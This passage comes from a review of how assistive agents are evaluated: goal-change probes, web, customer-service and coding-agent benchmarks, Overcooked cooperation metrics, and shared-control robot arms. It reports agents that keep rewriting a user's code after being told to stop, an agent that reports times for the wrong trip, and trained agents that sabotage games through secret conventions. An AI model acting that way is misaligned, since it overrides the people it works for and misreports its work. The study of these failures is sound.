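| Return | 75 | 69 | 69 |

The prompt helper is carrying a glass to the kitchen table when timing starts. It takes four more steps, turns around and brings all three items to the coffee table. The stubborn helper takes two items to the kitchen table, stands idle for a while, and then takes the third there too. For each item, the person has to walk three steps, pick it up, walk three steps back and put it down, which makes 24 actions for all three.

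The frozen helper does nothing after the person moves the plate. The person has to fetch the last three items from a cupboard as far away as the kitchen table, so the episode takes as long as it does with the stubborn helper and has the same return. Without the fourth measure, the frozen helper would look perfect.

The stubborn helper's return is only 6 points below the prompt helper's. If one episode in ten contains a change of mind and all the others score 80, the averages are 78.9 and 79.5. An evaluator would probably treat that 0.6-point difference as noise. The scoring must also follow the new goal, because if the program still checks the kitchen table, the stubborn helper will get credit for its mistakes.

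The evaluator should vary the time of the switch, the order of the tables and the helper's position. It is also useful to include two control episodes, one in which the person never switches and one in which they pick up the plate, wipe it and put it back. A helper that abandons the kitchen table in either episode is overreacting.

### Changing goals in homes and shared control

Online Watch-And-Help, a well-known test of household assistance, is similar to this setup but keeps the same goal throughout each episode. *NOPA* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the test, in which a helper watches someone set a table or stock a fridge in a simulated apartment and has to work out the goal while helping. The paper's formal model does allow the goal to change. *MindZero* (2026) still uses the test to evaluate a new method.

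The main measure is speedup, which is the number of steps the person needs alone divided by the number with the helper, minus 1. If a task takes 100 steps alone and 50 with help, the speedup is 1. Puig and colleagues' helper can also put an object back when it infers that nobody needs it. Without this ability, it made 11.2% more unnecessary changes to the apartment, but the speedup was only marginally lower. An evaluator who measured only speed would hardly notice that a helper was leaving objects out of place.

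A change of goal would be easy to add to this challenge, but its effect is hard to predict. The helper keeps 20 guesses about the goal and rejects any that don't fit the person's latest action. If none are left, it draws new ones from a neural network whose only inputs are the apartment's initial and current states. After the goal changes, the kitchen table may still have several plates on it, so the network could generate the old goal again.

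Researchers have simulated a change of mind with robot arms. Jeon, Losey and Sadigh (2020), in *Shared Autonomy with Learned Latent Actions*, had simulated users steer an arm towards one of two coffee cups, then switch to the other after a set number of timesteps. The software adds its own motion towards each cup in proportion to its confidence that the user wants it:

$$a_r=\sum_{g} b(g)\,(g-s)$$

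where *s* is the arm's position, *g* is the position of a cup and *b*(*g*) is the software's confidence in it. Suppose cup A is at 0, cup B is at 10, and the software is 90% sure of A. Its motion is then 0.9(0 − *s*) + 0.1(10 − *s*) = 1 − *s*. If the user can push towards B with a strength of at most 2, and the two motions have equal weight, the arm stops at *s* = 3 and gets no closer to B until the software's confidence changes.

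In the simulations, users who changed their goal late could not select the other cup, because the meaning of the joystick depended on the software's confidence. Early on, left and right selected a cup, but once that confidence was high for one cup, they selected how to grasp it.

Jeon and colleagues solved this by changing how the software learns what the joystick does. They trained it to minimise

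$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert e_a\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_g p(g)\log p(g)$$

Here *e<sub>a</sub>* is the difference between a demonstrated motion and the software's reproduction of it, *p*(*g*) is the share of joystick inputs that lead towards goal *g*, and λ is the weight of the second term. With two cups, the sum is 0 if every input leads to the same cup and about −0.69 if half lead to each, so the training favours a joystick that can still lead to either cup. With this term, the simulated users could switch goals.

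These users acted almost perfectly after changing their minds, which real users may not do. But *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) reports similar struggles in a robot-arm study with 12 participants. Users complained that one existing method "often resisted their inputs" and that another kept interrupting them because it predicted the wrong goal.

### Changing goals in web and dialogue tasks

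Language-model agents make it easier to script a change of mind, since the simulated user can put it in a message. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, adapted 165 tasks on copies of websites, including a shop, a map and a forum. They first ran an agent on an incomplete or incorrect request, then replayed the run and interrupted it after 60% of the actions. The message added a requirement, corrected an error or withdrew a detail. Their measure is

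$$SR(k)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[\tau_i\le k]$$

where *τ<sub>i</sub>* is the number of actions from the interruption to success in episode *i*. In other words, *SR*(*k*) is the share of episodes that succeed within *k* actions of the message.

The best of the six models, Claude Opus 4.5, reached about 50% within ten actions of an added requirement and 55% within 30. The other models also levelled off after about ten actions, and agents that had not adapted by then rarely did so later. All six models date from 2025, so today's agents would probably score higher.

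In one failed run, the user asked an agent to compare walking and driving times to a university, then added that the trip should start at Randyland. The agent may acknowledge such a message but leave the old starting point in the form, and so report times for the wrong trip. An evaluator who checked only whether the agent acknowledged the change would miss the failure.

An added requirement changed the average number of actions by less than one for every model. But on four tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded without the new information and failed with it, taking about 22 more actions when it had the information. The comparison runs never received the update, so the study measures how much agents gain from it but not how much they lose by getting it late.

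*AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025) tested customer-service agents on 315 banking, airline and retail tasks. A simulated customer works through a list of goals, such as unlocking a card and then disputing a charge. After each switch, the evaluator separately counts the turns until the agent acknowledges the new goal, uses a relevant tool and achieves the goal. If the customer switches at turn 10 and the agent does these things at turns 12, 13 and 15, the recovery times are 2, 3 and 5.

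On new airline tasks, the models' recovery rates and overall task scores gave different rankings:

| Model | Recovered from the switch | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.2% | 59.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 79.2% | 69.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.6% | 40.0% |

GPT-4o recovered from goal switches most often, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better on the tasks. One likely reason is that a switch counts as recovered if the agent acknowledges the new goal and does not transfer the customer to a human, even if the agent achieves nothing. The map agent that left the old starting point in the form would count as having recovered.

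The customers also often announce the switch, and many of the new goals follow the previous one without replacing it. Someone who unlocks a card and then disputes a charge, for example, hasn't changed their mind about the card. These features make the test easier than one in which the person silently moves a plate to another table. The breakdown by type of customer is unreliable, because the paper gives two recovery rates, 75.6% and 92.2%, for the same type.

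### When the person's correction is wrong

In the apartment probe, the person is right by definition. *Benchmarking Coding Agents When Users Touch the Code* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tests the opposite case, in which a simulated user makes plausible but mistaken edits to the same code while the agent works. Its framework, SWE-Touch, uses real software bugs from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, where automated tests determine whether an agent has fixed the bug.

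Another agent writes the edits, which average seven changed lines. Tan and colleagues checked that each edit alone did not fix the bug, and that a known repair fixed it alone but not when combined with the edit. The edit appears when the agent reaches the relevant code, and the user explains it in a message. If the agent removes the edit, the program can apply it again, up to three times in total.

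The nine models' average solve rate on the 200 tasks fell by 7.7 percentage points, with losses ranging from 1.3 points for GPT-5.5 to 16.5 for Qwen3-Coder-480B. MiniMax M2.7 and M2.5 had almost the same score when working alone but lost 13.8 and 9.5 points. The losses came from the conflict rather than the interruption, since the average for seven of the models changed by only 0.1 points when the simulated user made a small edit that helped with the repair.

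Tan and colleagues then audited all 526 runs in which a model failed a task it had solved alone. In 63.3% of them, the user's mistake was still active in the final code. In another 13.9%, the agent had replaced it with a different mistake. Claude Opus 4.8 left the user's mistake in place in only 17.2% of its audited failures, but replaced it with a different mistake in 37.9%. Models that revised or removed the user's edit more often in these runs tended to lose fewer points overall.

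A rule that an agent should always accept the person's corrections would therefore fail on these tasks. But some agents may have kept the mistaken edit because they never noticed that the code had changed, rather than out of deference. Tan and colleagues also tested four models with the edit but no message, and all four still solved fewer tasks, by 1 to 9.5 points. The message without the edit had no consistent effect.

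How the agent should respond is also debatable. By the third message, the simulated user insists that the agent stop reverting or rewriting their code. An agent that keeps doing so passes if the bug is gone, although in most settings it would be ignoring a correction. A good colleague would explain the conflict and ask the user what to do. But the simulated user's instructions forbid it from expressing any doubt, and only the final code counts, so an agent that explained the problem and then respected the user's decision would fail. SWE-Touch measures whether agents can complete a task despite a wrong edit, but not whether they handle the disagreement well.

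### Simulated users built from recordings

Scripts written from scratch depend on what their writers think people object to. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) instead started from 89 recorded sessions of people working with coding agents. The users' messages cannot simply be replayed to a new agent. For example, a complaint that the original agent saved a change too early makes no sense if the new agent waits.

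SWE-WhatIf uses language models to extract what the user wanted, what they would accept, and what led them to make or drop each request. The simulated user checks these conditions after every turn, and complains about an early save only if the new agent makes one. The score combines the share of goals met, *s*, with the number of messages the user had to send:

$$\text{score}=s\times\frac{n_{\text{real}}+1}{n_{\text{sim}}+1}$$

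Here *n*<sub>real</sub> and *n*<sub>sim</sub> are the numbers of messages that the real and simulated users sent after the opening request. If the real user sent five messages and the new agent meets 80% of the goals after the simulated user sends eleven, the agent's score is 0.8 × 6/12 = 0.4. If the simulated user had sent only five, the score would be 0.8. Unlike a plain success rate, this score falls when the user has to steer the agent more.

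To check whether the simulated users responded to the right things, Kim and colleagues told one agent to repeat the actions that the real user had objected to and another to avoid them. The agent told to avoid them scored better on 52 tasks and worse on 23, a win rate of 66.3% when ties count as half a win. With three other kinds of simulated user, the rate was between 51% and 56%, which could easily be chance. One of these three followed a script of the user's recorded messages. In 96% of its replays, it let the agent carry on at least once where the real user had stepped in.

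The new simulated users make mistakes too. In 52% of replays, they asked for extra work that the real user never requested. They also react only to things the recording gives evidence about, so if a new agent makes a mistake that the old one never made, the simulated user may say nothing. The method is therefore better at finding known failures than new ones.

The replays can still reveal differences that an overall score hides. Kim and colleagues compared five models on 58 tasks, 23 of which included requests that came up only in certain situations, such as after a failed test. GPT-6 Sol came first on the other 35 tasks but fourth on these 23, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 went from fourth to first. These groups are small and each model attempted each task only once, so the rankings could change with more runs.

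### Choosing the cases and the right answers

Like a search for failures, tests on hand-picked situations do not show how often a helper fails in normal use. Suppose a helper fails 40% of the probes in which the person changes goals. This failure will affect about 0.8% of real episodes if people change goals in 2% of them, and 12% if they do so in 30%. The evaluator needs records of real use to know which is closer. Tan and colleagues found that 59% of sessions in one collection of recordings contained changes made by the user, but this doesn't show how many of those changes conflicted with the task.

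Knott and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect score doesn't show how an agent would handle situations that nobody thought to include. An average over the probes can also hide a failure on one of them, so evaluators should report each probe's result separately.

Ambiguous cases are a harder problem. Knott and colleagues left them out and found that they were fairly rare. In one example, a soup needs both an onion and a dish. If the partner is already holding a dish, the helper should fetch the onion, but if the partner's hands are empty, the right choice could depend on what the partner likes to do. These cases are among the most important for an assistive agent because the right answer depends on the person. Knott and colleagues suggest accepting any of several reasonable responses. A script could also give the helper evidence earlier in the episode. For example, if the partner has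 fetched the dish for each of the last three soups, the helper should probably leave the dish to them.

Designers may also disagree about whether the helper should follow the person. In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017), a user steers a robot arm towards one of two bottles, but the robot has information that the other is the better choice. If the user seems adaptable, the robot steers towards the better bottle on the assumption that they will follow. In the apartment probe, this would count as serving the wrong goal. Before running such a probe, the evaluator has to decide whether the person's choice is final or whether the helper may steer them towards a better one.

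Once a suite is public, developers can also train agents to pass it. If the person in the apartment always switches at step 40, a helper could learn to stop at step 40 without paying attention to the plate. Random timing and the control episodes would expose this. Knott and colleagues developed their method on existing kitchens and then wrote the final tests for four new ones, partly to avoid fitting the method to the kitchens they knew. Training on probes can still be useful, because a helper that has practised moving out of the way in a thousand kitchens may well be a better partner. The evaluator should then test it in kitchens it has never seen.

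## Who did the work and who was in the way in games with human partners

Probe episodes are scripted, but real players choose their own actions, so researchers have to work out from the trajectory who did what. Overcooked suits this work because researchers can log every onion, plate and step, even though the score depends only on served soups.

### Tracing one onion

Biswas and colleagues count how often one player's action makes the other's possible. They first translate a recorded game into STRIPS, a notation for planning problems. Each action gets a list of facts that must hold before it, called preconditions, and a list of facts that it makes true. Two actions by different players form a link, or interdependence, if

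$$\mathrm{add}(a_j^{\,t})\subseteq\mathrm{pre}(a_i^{\,t+k})$$

Here add is what the giver *j* makes true at timestep *t*, and pre is what the receiver *i* needs for an action *k* timesteps later.

Suppose a person in the Counter Circuit kitchen passes the helper the last onion for a soup:

| Timestep | Player | Action | What it needs | What it makes true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Person | Puts the onion on the central counter | Onion in hand, free counter | Onion on counter |
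| 20 | Helper | Picks up the onion | Onion on counter | Onion in the helper's hand |
| 23 | Helper | Puts it in the pot | Onion in the helper's hand, room in the pot | Onion in pot |
| 50 | Helper | Serves the soup | Soup in the helper's hand | Soup served |

The person put an onion on the counter at timestep 12, and the helper's action at timestep 20 required it to be there, so the two actions form a link.

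A link is constructive if the object contributes to the goal and does not go in a circle. This onion meets both conditions because it ends up in a served soup, the person never gets it back unchanged, and the helper has not held it before. If the helper put the onion back on the counter and the person had to fetch it, there would be two links, neither constructive. A link also isn't constructive if the onion is still in the pot when time runs out.

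The second condition can exclude useful handovers. Biswas and colleagues give the example of a nurse in a rescue team who briefly hands a medical kit to a colleague, takes it back and treats a victim with it. The kit returns unchanged, so the handover looks like a pointless loop unless the analyst adds a label such as "passed temporarily" to the kit's state. The count also misses cooperation without handovers. It finds no links between two cooks who each fill their own pot and stay out of each other's way, though they may be an excellent team.

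### Equal scores with and without cooperation

Biswas and colleagues tested four agents: COLE, MEP, FCP and HSP, the last using the method from Yu and colleagues' study of players with their own preferences. All four had trained with varied simulated partners, mainly to earn a high score. The agents played in Forced Coordination, where neither cook can make a soup alone, and in Counter Circuit, where passing onions is quicker but optional.

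In Counter Circuit, two copies of COLE scored 120 points by serving six soups, and so did two copies of HSP. The HSP cooks worked almost entirely independently, with only 1.8 constructive links per game, compared with 10.2 for the COLE pair.

When the partner was a model of human play, the agents with the higher scores cooperated less. HSP scored 160 with 4.5 links and MEP scored 140 with 1.1, while COLE and FCP each scored 100, with 7.5 and 6.0 links. MEP's link count is doubtful, though, because the paper reports the same counts for MEP with this partner as with a copy of itself, in both kitchens.

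Next came a scripted partner that kept putting onions on the central counter for the agent to cook and serve. An offer here means an action, such as putting down an onion, that the other player could build on. These are averages over 50 runs:

| Agent | Score | Constructive links | Links if both cooks had followed the plan | Offers the agent did not take up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 36 | 0.60 | 4.4 | 89% |
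| MEP | 43 | 0.83 | 6.6 | 76% |
| HSP | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| FCP | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The paper's text gives 1.83 links for MEP and its table gives 0.83, but both are far below 6.6. The fourth column probably has zeros because HSP and FCP served no soup, so no onion could reach the goal. HSP had scored 160 with the model of human play, but it served nothing with a partner who kept offering it onions.

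### Offers that human players made

Biswas and colleagues recruited 36 students aged 18 to 31 for the test with people. Five took part in a pilot, leaving 31 for the final study. Nearly two-thirds of the 36 had never played Overcooked. Each participant played 16 rounds, with a different trained partner in each.

| Agent | Counter Circuit: score | Links | Offers not taken up | Forced Coordination: score | Links | Offers not taken up |
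|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76 | 1.9 | 70% | 57 | 11.4 | 38% |
| MEP | 50 | 0.9 | 82% | 44 | 8.7 | 40% |
| HSP | 41 | 1.4 | 81% | 61 | 12.1 | 41% |
| FCP | 23 | 1.0 | 98% | 35 | 7.1 | 37% |

In Forced Coordination, the correlation between score and constructive links was 0.81. In Counter Circuit it was 0.19, so differences in cooperation account for less than 4% of the variation in scores. The paper gives no significance test for the Counter Circuit correlation.

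The strong correlation in Forced Coordination follows largely from the layout. One cook has the onions and dishes and the other has the pots, so every soup needs three onions and a dish passed across the counter, which makes four links. COLE's average of 56.87 points equals 2.84 soups, and at four links each that gives 11.4, the number of links in the table. The score is a good measure of cooperation there because the cooks can't make soup without cooperating. In Counter Circuit, by contrast, COLE and its partners averaged one link for every two soups.

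The agents did not take up 70% to 98% of offers in Counter Circuit, but some of those offers were probably not invitations. A player may put down an onion to free their hands or to pick up a plate. Even in Forced Coordination, where the pair can't score without handovers, the agents left 37% to 41% of offers. Some of these may be spare onions or items still on the counter when time ran out. The difference between the two kitchens is therefore better evidence of unresponsive agents than the Counter Circuit figures alone. Biswas and colleagues add that some players preferred to work independently.

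The players were less critical. In Counter Circuit, they rated their agreement with two statements on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.33 for the statement that their partner had responded to their attempts to work together, and 3.31 for the statement that the partner had tried to work with them. Both averages are significantly above the neutral 3, although the test treats 169 ratings as independent when at most 36 people gave them. Players who see soups being delivered may well feel that their partner is cooperating and forget the onions still lying on the counter.

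Constructive links can also serve as a training signal. Biswas and colleagues trained three of the methods with the reward

$$r=r_{\text{task}}+0.3\,r_{\text{teaming}}$$

where the second term counts constructive links. The number of links rose during training and the task reward stayed about the same. They did not report a test of these agents with people. For an assistive agent, such a reward could also be a mistake, since some people would rather make the soup themselves than have a partner who keeps handing them onions.

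### A flat score while the division of work changes

The number of links is a poor measure of how much each player did. In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2026) recorded who delivered each dish. Participants played 20 episodes in the small Cramped Room kitchen, either with another person or with an agent trained by playing with itself. After the researchers excluded inactive participants, 23 people with an AI partner and 18 human pairs remained.

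The human pairs improved steadily. The pairs with an AI partner showed no statistically significant change in score, but the people in them delivered a growing share of the dishes. The agent's policy was fixed, so this shift must have started with the players.

Suppose a pair plays 20 episodes and serves six soups in each, scoring 120 every time. In the first episode, the agent delivers five soups and the person one. In the last, they deliver three each. The person's deliveries have tripled, but someone who sees only the scores would conclude that the person learned nothing.

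McDonald and Gonzalez suggest that the agent could do most of the task alone, so what people learned made little difference to the score. If so, the agent was compensating for a beginner, instead of a person compensating for the agent, and the flat line can't show whether the agent was easy to work with. Two people have to work out how to cook together before they score well, and their rising scores reflect that process.

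The reason people took over the deliveries is less clear, because several explanations would produce the same curve. McDonald and Gonzalez think that players preferred finishing a dish to putting onions in the pot. Perhaps players found the last step satisfying and gradually took it over from the agent, which had been doing it for them. The agent may also have filled the pots so quickly that serving was the only job left. Or some players may have thought that only their own deliveries counted toward the bonus of 3 cents per dish.

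A player's share of deliveries can also misrepresent their share of the work. Before anyone can deliver a soup, someone has to put three onions in the pot and fetch a dish. A player who only carries finished soups to the serving area can make 100% of the deliveries while doing a small part of the work. To find out who did the work, an evaluator should count each of these jobs separately.

The exclusion rule could hide the worst cases of takeover. McDonald and Gonzalez dropped people who did nothing in at least 97.5% of timesteps, or who left the web page for 90% of an episode. Most of them had probably stopped paying attention, but a player may also stop pressing keys because their partner leaves them nothing to do, and the rule would exclude both. It removed 6 of the 29 people with an AI partner and 4 of the 40 in human pairs. These numbers are too small to show a real difference, but the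 excluded episodes would be worth watching before they are discarded. McDonald and Gonzalez present the study as a demonstration of their software, not as a definitive experiment.

### Counting collisions

Obstruction is easier to count than takeover because the game can log each failed step. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* defines a collision as an attempted move that the other player blocks. Forty people each played 35 one-minute episodes, one with each of seven agents in each of five kitchens, without knowing which agent was which. The paper's own agent, SBC, had the fewest collisions per delivery. It had trained with partners that took unusual routes because they avoided certain places in the kitchen.

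Dividing collisions by deliveries mixes obstruction with speed. If two agents each cause six collisions in a minute, but one pair serves three soups and the other serves one, the results are 2 and 6 collisions per delivery. If a pair serves nothing, the ratio is undefined. Collisions per minute would avoid both problems but would favour an agent that stays in a corner, so it is best to report collisions and deliveries separately.

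A collision count also depends on how the person reacts. Someone who holds down a key against a parked agent can produce ten collisions in a few seconds, while a player who stops and waits produces none, even though the agent did the same thing in both games. You also can't tell from the count who was at fault, since a person can walk into a helper that is busy at the pot.

The study also counted handovers, in which one player receives an item from the other, and the results fit those of Biswas and colleagues. Games with an agent called E3T averaged almost as many deliveries as games with SBC (2.6 versus 2.9), but only 0.7 handovers compared with 2.2. These averages include Forced Coordination, where handovers are unavoidable, so the difference could be larger or smaller in kitchens where they are optional.

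In one replay from Counter Circuit, a person passes an ingredient to an agent that trained only with copies of itself. The agent doesn't take it, collides with the person and carries on alone. The collision count includes the bump, but it doesn't show that the agent left the ingredient on the counter.

### Asking the players

A questionnaire can detect a patient player's irritation. Zhang and colleagues asked their 73 participants to rate the statement "The agent frequently got in my way" from 1 to 5 after each 200-timestep game in Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring. Participants rated the paper's own agent, CECP, lowest for interference and frustration.

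CECP also had the highest average score, which makes the ratings harder to interpret. Players who have just served many soups may be more forgiving about a blocked path. The ratings could also be accurate, since a partner who stays out of the way leaves more time for cooking and so helps raise the score. An evaluator could test these explanations by comparing games with equal scores and checking whether those with more waiting and detours still get worse ratings.

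In the study of *CooT*, people's opinions clearly did not just follow the score. Its 36 participants played eight rounds of Coordination Ring in a row with each of four agents, then rated each agent:

| Agent | Average score | Collaboration | Adaptivity | Chosen as best partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of recorded play | 51.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 5 |
| MEP | 53.0 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 8 |
| HSP | 40.5 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 5 |
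| CooT | 63.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 18 |

The imitating agent scored 10 points more than HSP but got a lower rating for collaboration. It scored almost as high as MEP, but its rating trailed MEP's by twice as much as it trailed HSP's. An evaluator who saw only the scores would miss this difference between the imitator and MEP, though it is unclear from the ratings what bothered participants.

Each participant in the CooT study wrote one free-form comment per agent, 144 in all. A language model sorted the comments by whether they mentioned adaptation or bad behaviour, and the researchers checked the results. Nine of the 36 participants mentioned that CooT had adapted, more than for any other agent, but the other 27 may have noticed it too and written about something else. Free-form comments can therefore help researchers discover a problem, but they are a poor measure of how common it is.

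*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023), an earlier study of the same kitchen with 25 players, reported complaints that two of the agents would often "block" players and "just stood around the onions and did nothing". A collision count could completely miss the second problem, because players don't bump into an agent that stands where nobody wants to walk.

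It's unclear from the comment why the agent stood still. Qu and colleagues' cooks did so because they lost points for moving. Sarkar and colleagues describe another possible cause, a training method meant to produce variety by rewarding each new agent for doing badly with the earlier ones. An agent trained this way can learn to put a plate in an odd place at the start as a secret handshake, and to stop cooperating if its partner doesn't pick the plate up.

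One remedy is to start some training games with a mixture of partners and then switch to a copy of the agent without warning. An agent that has already sabotaged the game then loses points with its own copy. Players scored an average of 3.68 with an agent built from partners trained this way, and 2.48 with one built without it.

The table compares what each kind of evidence would probably show for five events:

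| Event | Collision count | Rating of "got in my way" | Free comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person keeps pushing against a parked helper | Many | High | Likely to mention blocking |
| The person sees the helper in the way and waits | None | High if it happens often | May mention waiting |
| Both step towards the same square, then the helper gives way | One | Low | Unlikely to mention it |
| The helper stands idle in a corner | None | Low | May say that it did nothing |
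| The helper leaves an onion that the person passed to it | None | Low | May say that it ignored the person |

Only the collision count comes with exact times. A researcher can use these times to find the collisions in a recording, but should also look for long waits and detours, which the count leaves out. Ratings and comments can help the researcher choose which games to watch.

### Deadlock in a one-person corridor

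Some kitchens have passages that only one cook can use at a time. If two cooks enter from opposite ends, they block each other until one backs out.

Coordination Ring has the same problem on a loop. Cooks who walk in the same direction never meet head-on, but if they walk in opposite directions, they meet before either has gone more than halfway round. Either direction works if both cooks use it, so training can produce agents of both kinds. Zhang and colleagues placed their simulated training partners in the bottom left corner of the loop, holding an onion. Some preferred to go up (clockwise) and others right (counterclockwise). A person who has just got used to one agent can therefore collide with the next.

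A standoff can last when an agent chooses its action based only on the current positions and objects, and always makes the same choice in the same situation. If it pushes forward and the person doesn't move, the situation is the same at the next timestep, so it pushes again. Carroll and colleagues' simulated players got stuck this way until the researchers made them take a random action.

Randomness helps because the standoff ends when exactly one player backs out. If the person does so with probability *h* in each round and the agent with probability *q*, the chance that the round ends the standoff is

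$$P=h(1-q)+q(1-h)$$

Two players stay stuck if neither ever backs out, or if both always back out and return at the same time. If each independently backs out 10% of the time, the probability *P* that exactly one backs out in a given round is 0.18, and the standoff lasts 5.6 rounds on average.

Now suppose that the person backs out half the time. The average length is then the same for any agent:

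| How often the agent backs out | Average length of standoff | Standoffs that end with only the person backing out |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 2 rounds | 100% |
| Half the time | 2 rounds | 50% |
| Always | 2 rounds | 0% |

In this model, the pair loses no more time with a stubborn agent than with a considerate one, so the score would be about the same, but with the stubborn agent it is the person who has to walk back. The person may learn that this agent never gives way and start to back out immediately. *P* then rises to 1 and the standoff lasts only one round. The score improves and collisions decrease because the person has given in. An evaluator can detect this by counting how often each partner backs out and checking whether that changes from game to game.

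### Short games and players with little at stake

Most of these games last about a minute, which is long enough for a collision but often too short to tell whether an agent that ignores an offer is merely slow to adapt. People also have little time to change their own behaviour. The growing share of deliveries in McDonald and Gonzalez's study appeared over 20 episodes with the same partner, and would not have been visible if the partner had changed every round. Even those 20 episodes were part of a session of about 15 minutes. Someone who shares a kitchen with a robot for a year might get used to its habits, or might come to find a small annoyance unbearable.

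The players were students or people recruited online, and many were new to the game. Beginners may blame themselves when the partner ignores an onion, because they don't yet know what a good partner would do. Experienced players notice more of the partner's mistakes but can work around more of them. Zhang and colleagues recruited people aged 19 to 72, a wider age range than that of the students in Biswas and colleagues' study, but none of these studies focused on people who depend on physical assistance.

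These games are only weak evidence about takeover because, as in the Minecraft study, participants had little reason to care who did the work. Those paid per soup may even be glad when the agent does everything.

Researchers could detect takeover more easily by asking players before the game which job they want to keep. If a player chooses to serve the soups, the trajectory will show how often they reach the pot with a dish after the helper has already taken the soup.

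## Studies of shared control in which people disliked faster help

Someone who eats with the help of a robot arm may care a great deal about who moves the fork. Such arms often use **shared control**, also called shared autonomy, in which the arm's motion combines the person's command with the software's plan. In some tests, people did not prefer the version that finished sooner.

### How shared control combines two commands

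The most common method is blending. *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* gives the formula

$$a_{\text{output}}=\alpha\,a_{\text{robot}}+(1-\alpha)\,a_{\text{user}}$$

where *a*<sub>user</sub> is the person's command, *a*<sub>robot</sub> is the software's, and α sets the software's share. At α = 0 the person steers alone, and at α = 1 the software does.

Suppose the person pushes the joystick to the right while the software plans to move the arm forward at the same speed. At α = 0.25, the arm moves at an angle of 18 degrees from the direction the person chose. The difference is 45 degrees at α = 0.5 and 72 degrees at α = 0.75.

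Many systems raise α as the software becomes more confident about the goal. In the robot-arm trials of *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, the confidence was

$$\text{confidence}=\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{d}{D}\right)$$

where *d* is the distance from the hand to the nearest object and *D* is a cutoff. If *D* is 40 cm, the person gets no help until the hand is within 40 cm of an object, and confidence reaches 0.75 at 10 cm.

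Blending two sensible commands can produce a bad one. If the person steers left around a vase and the software steers right, an equal blend hits the vase. The second method in the trials takes the person's current command into account before choosing the software's motion. It also helps from the start, by moving towards all the likely objects at once, so it can fairly be called "constant help".

### A faster arm that people did not prefer

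In the grasping trial with the canteen, the block and the cup, the ten participants picked up each object once in each mode. With constant help they were faster and moved the joystick less, and they noticed that they were quicker. But when asked whether they would like to use each system, they gave blending an average of 4.9 out of 7 and constant help 4.1. On a scale from 1 (prefer blending) to 7 (prefer constant help), their average was 2.9.

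Neither result is statistically significant, so the trial doesn't show that people in general prefer the slower mode. But a clear gain in speed didn't lead this group to prefer the faster one. The participants felt significantly more in control with blending.

This surprised the researchers. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* cites earlier work by Dragan and Srinivasa, by Hauser, and by Gombolay and colleagues in which satisfaction rose with speed, even when people gave up some control. The ease of the task may explain part of the difference. All ten participants had experience in robotics and needed little help to pick up a cup, while people in earlier studies had favoured more help when the task was hard.

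The average also combines people who used constant help in very different ways. Some let the arm move mostly on its own and only nudged it towards the right object, and they tended to like this help. Those who preferred blending often pushed against the software. One participant disliked constant help at first but came to prefer it slightly. Others had little time to change their minds, since only three grasps were recorded per mode.

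*On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction* (Kim, Hazlett et al., 2010) reports a three-week study of ten people with spinal cord injury, randomly divided into two groups. One group steered a robot arm manually. The other clicked on an object on a screen, and the arm fetched it. The automatic group finished sooner and with fewer clicks, but gave the arm a lower average rating on a questionnaire about its effect on their lives. On a scale from −3 to +3, the automatic group averaged 2.00 and the manual group 2.19.

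The difference of 0.19 is small compared with the automatic group's standard deviation of 0.67, and no participant rated both modes. The speed advantage is also doubtful. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* notes that completion times in the later journal version were indistinguishable, and *Cyber Human Interaction* (2022) describes no significant difference in time, but more effort in manual mode. The study is therefore better evidence that people will accept extra effort than that they will accept delay.

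In the automatic group, people who needed more clicks were much less satisfied (a correlation of −0.90). In the manual group, the correlation was only −0.30 and not significant. Satisfaction was about the same in both groups when the software worked at its best. People seem to have forgiven their own clumsiness more readily than the software's, though groups this small can easily produce a strong correlation by chance.

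### Who chooses the bite

The feeding experiment in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* was harder than the grasping trial. Its 22 participants, none of them disabled, had to position a fork above one of three bites of food. The joystick controlled only two kinds of movement at a time, so they had to keep pressing a button to switch between them. Everyone made five attempts with each of four methods:

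| Method | Performance | Feeling of control | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct control | Most joystick movement; about as slow as blending | Highest | Ranked above blending and full autonomy, but not significantly |
| Blending | No significant gain in speed or success over direct control | Second | Lowest average rank |
| Constant help | Faster than direct control and blending; highest success rate | Third | Ranked significantly above blending |
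| Full autonomy | Fastest; no joystick movement | Lowest | Ranked below direct control, but not significantly |

People leaned towards direct control over full autonomy, even though direct control was slower and took more work. However, their rankings of direct control and constant help did not differ significantly.

Many participants disliked full autonomy because the software chose the bite. One said that it was the fastest and easiest method but "did not account for the marshmallow I wanted". Participants did not name a bite beforehand under this method, so an unwanted bite could not count as a failure in the success rate. Another participant said that full autonomy "made me feel inadequate", which no measure of fork positions would have detected.

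The complaints about blending were instead that its help came too late. The software was not confident enough to help for 69% of the time, and it took 29 seconds on average to reach the confidence threshold. By then the person had already turned the fork to face the plate, which was the hardest part. One participant said that "most of the hard work was done by me".

Constant help had the highest success rate, but it ignored people's corrections. When the software misjudged a bite's position and the person tried to correct the fork, the software kept pulling the fork back to the wrong place.

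In a later experiment, reported in *Is More Autonomy Always Better?*, Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues (2020) had ten people with mobility impairments eat fruit from a robot's fork, and showed videos of the robot to eight more online. The person chose the food in every version. In the least automated version, the person also decided how the fork should pierce the fruit, when it should approach the mouth, and at what angle. Each of the other versions automated one of these three decisions.

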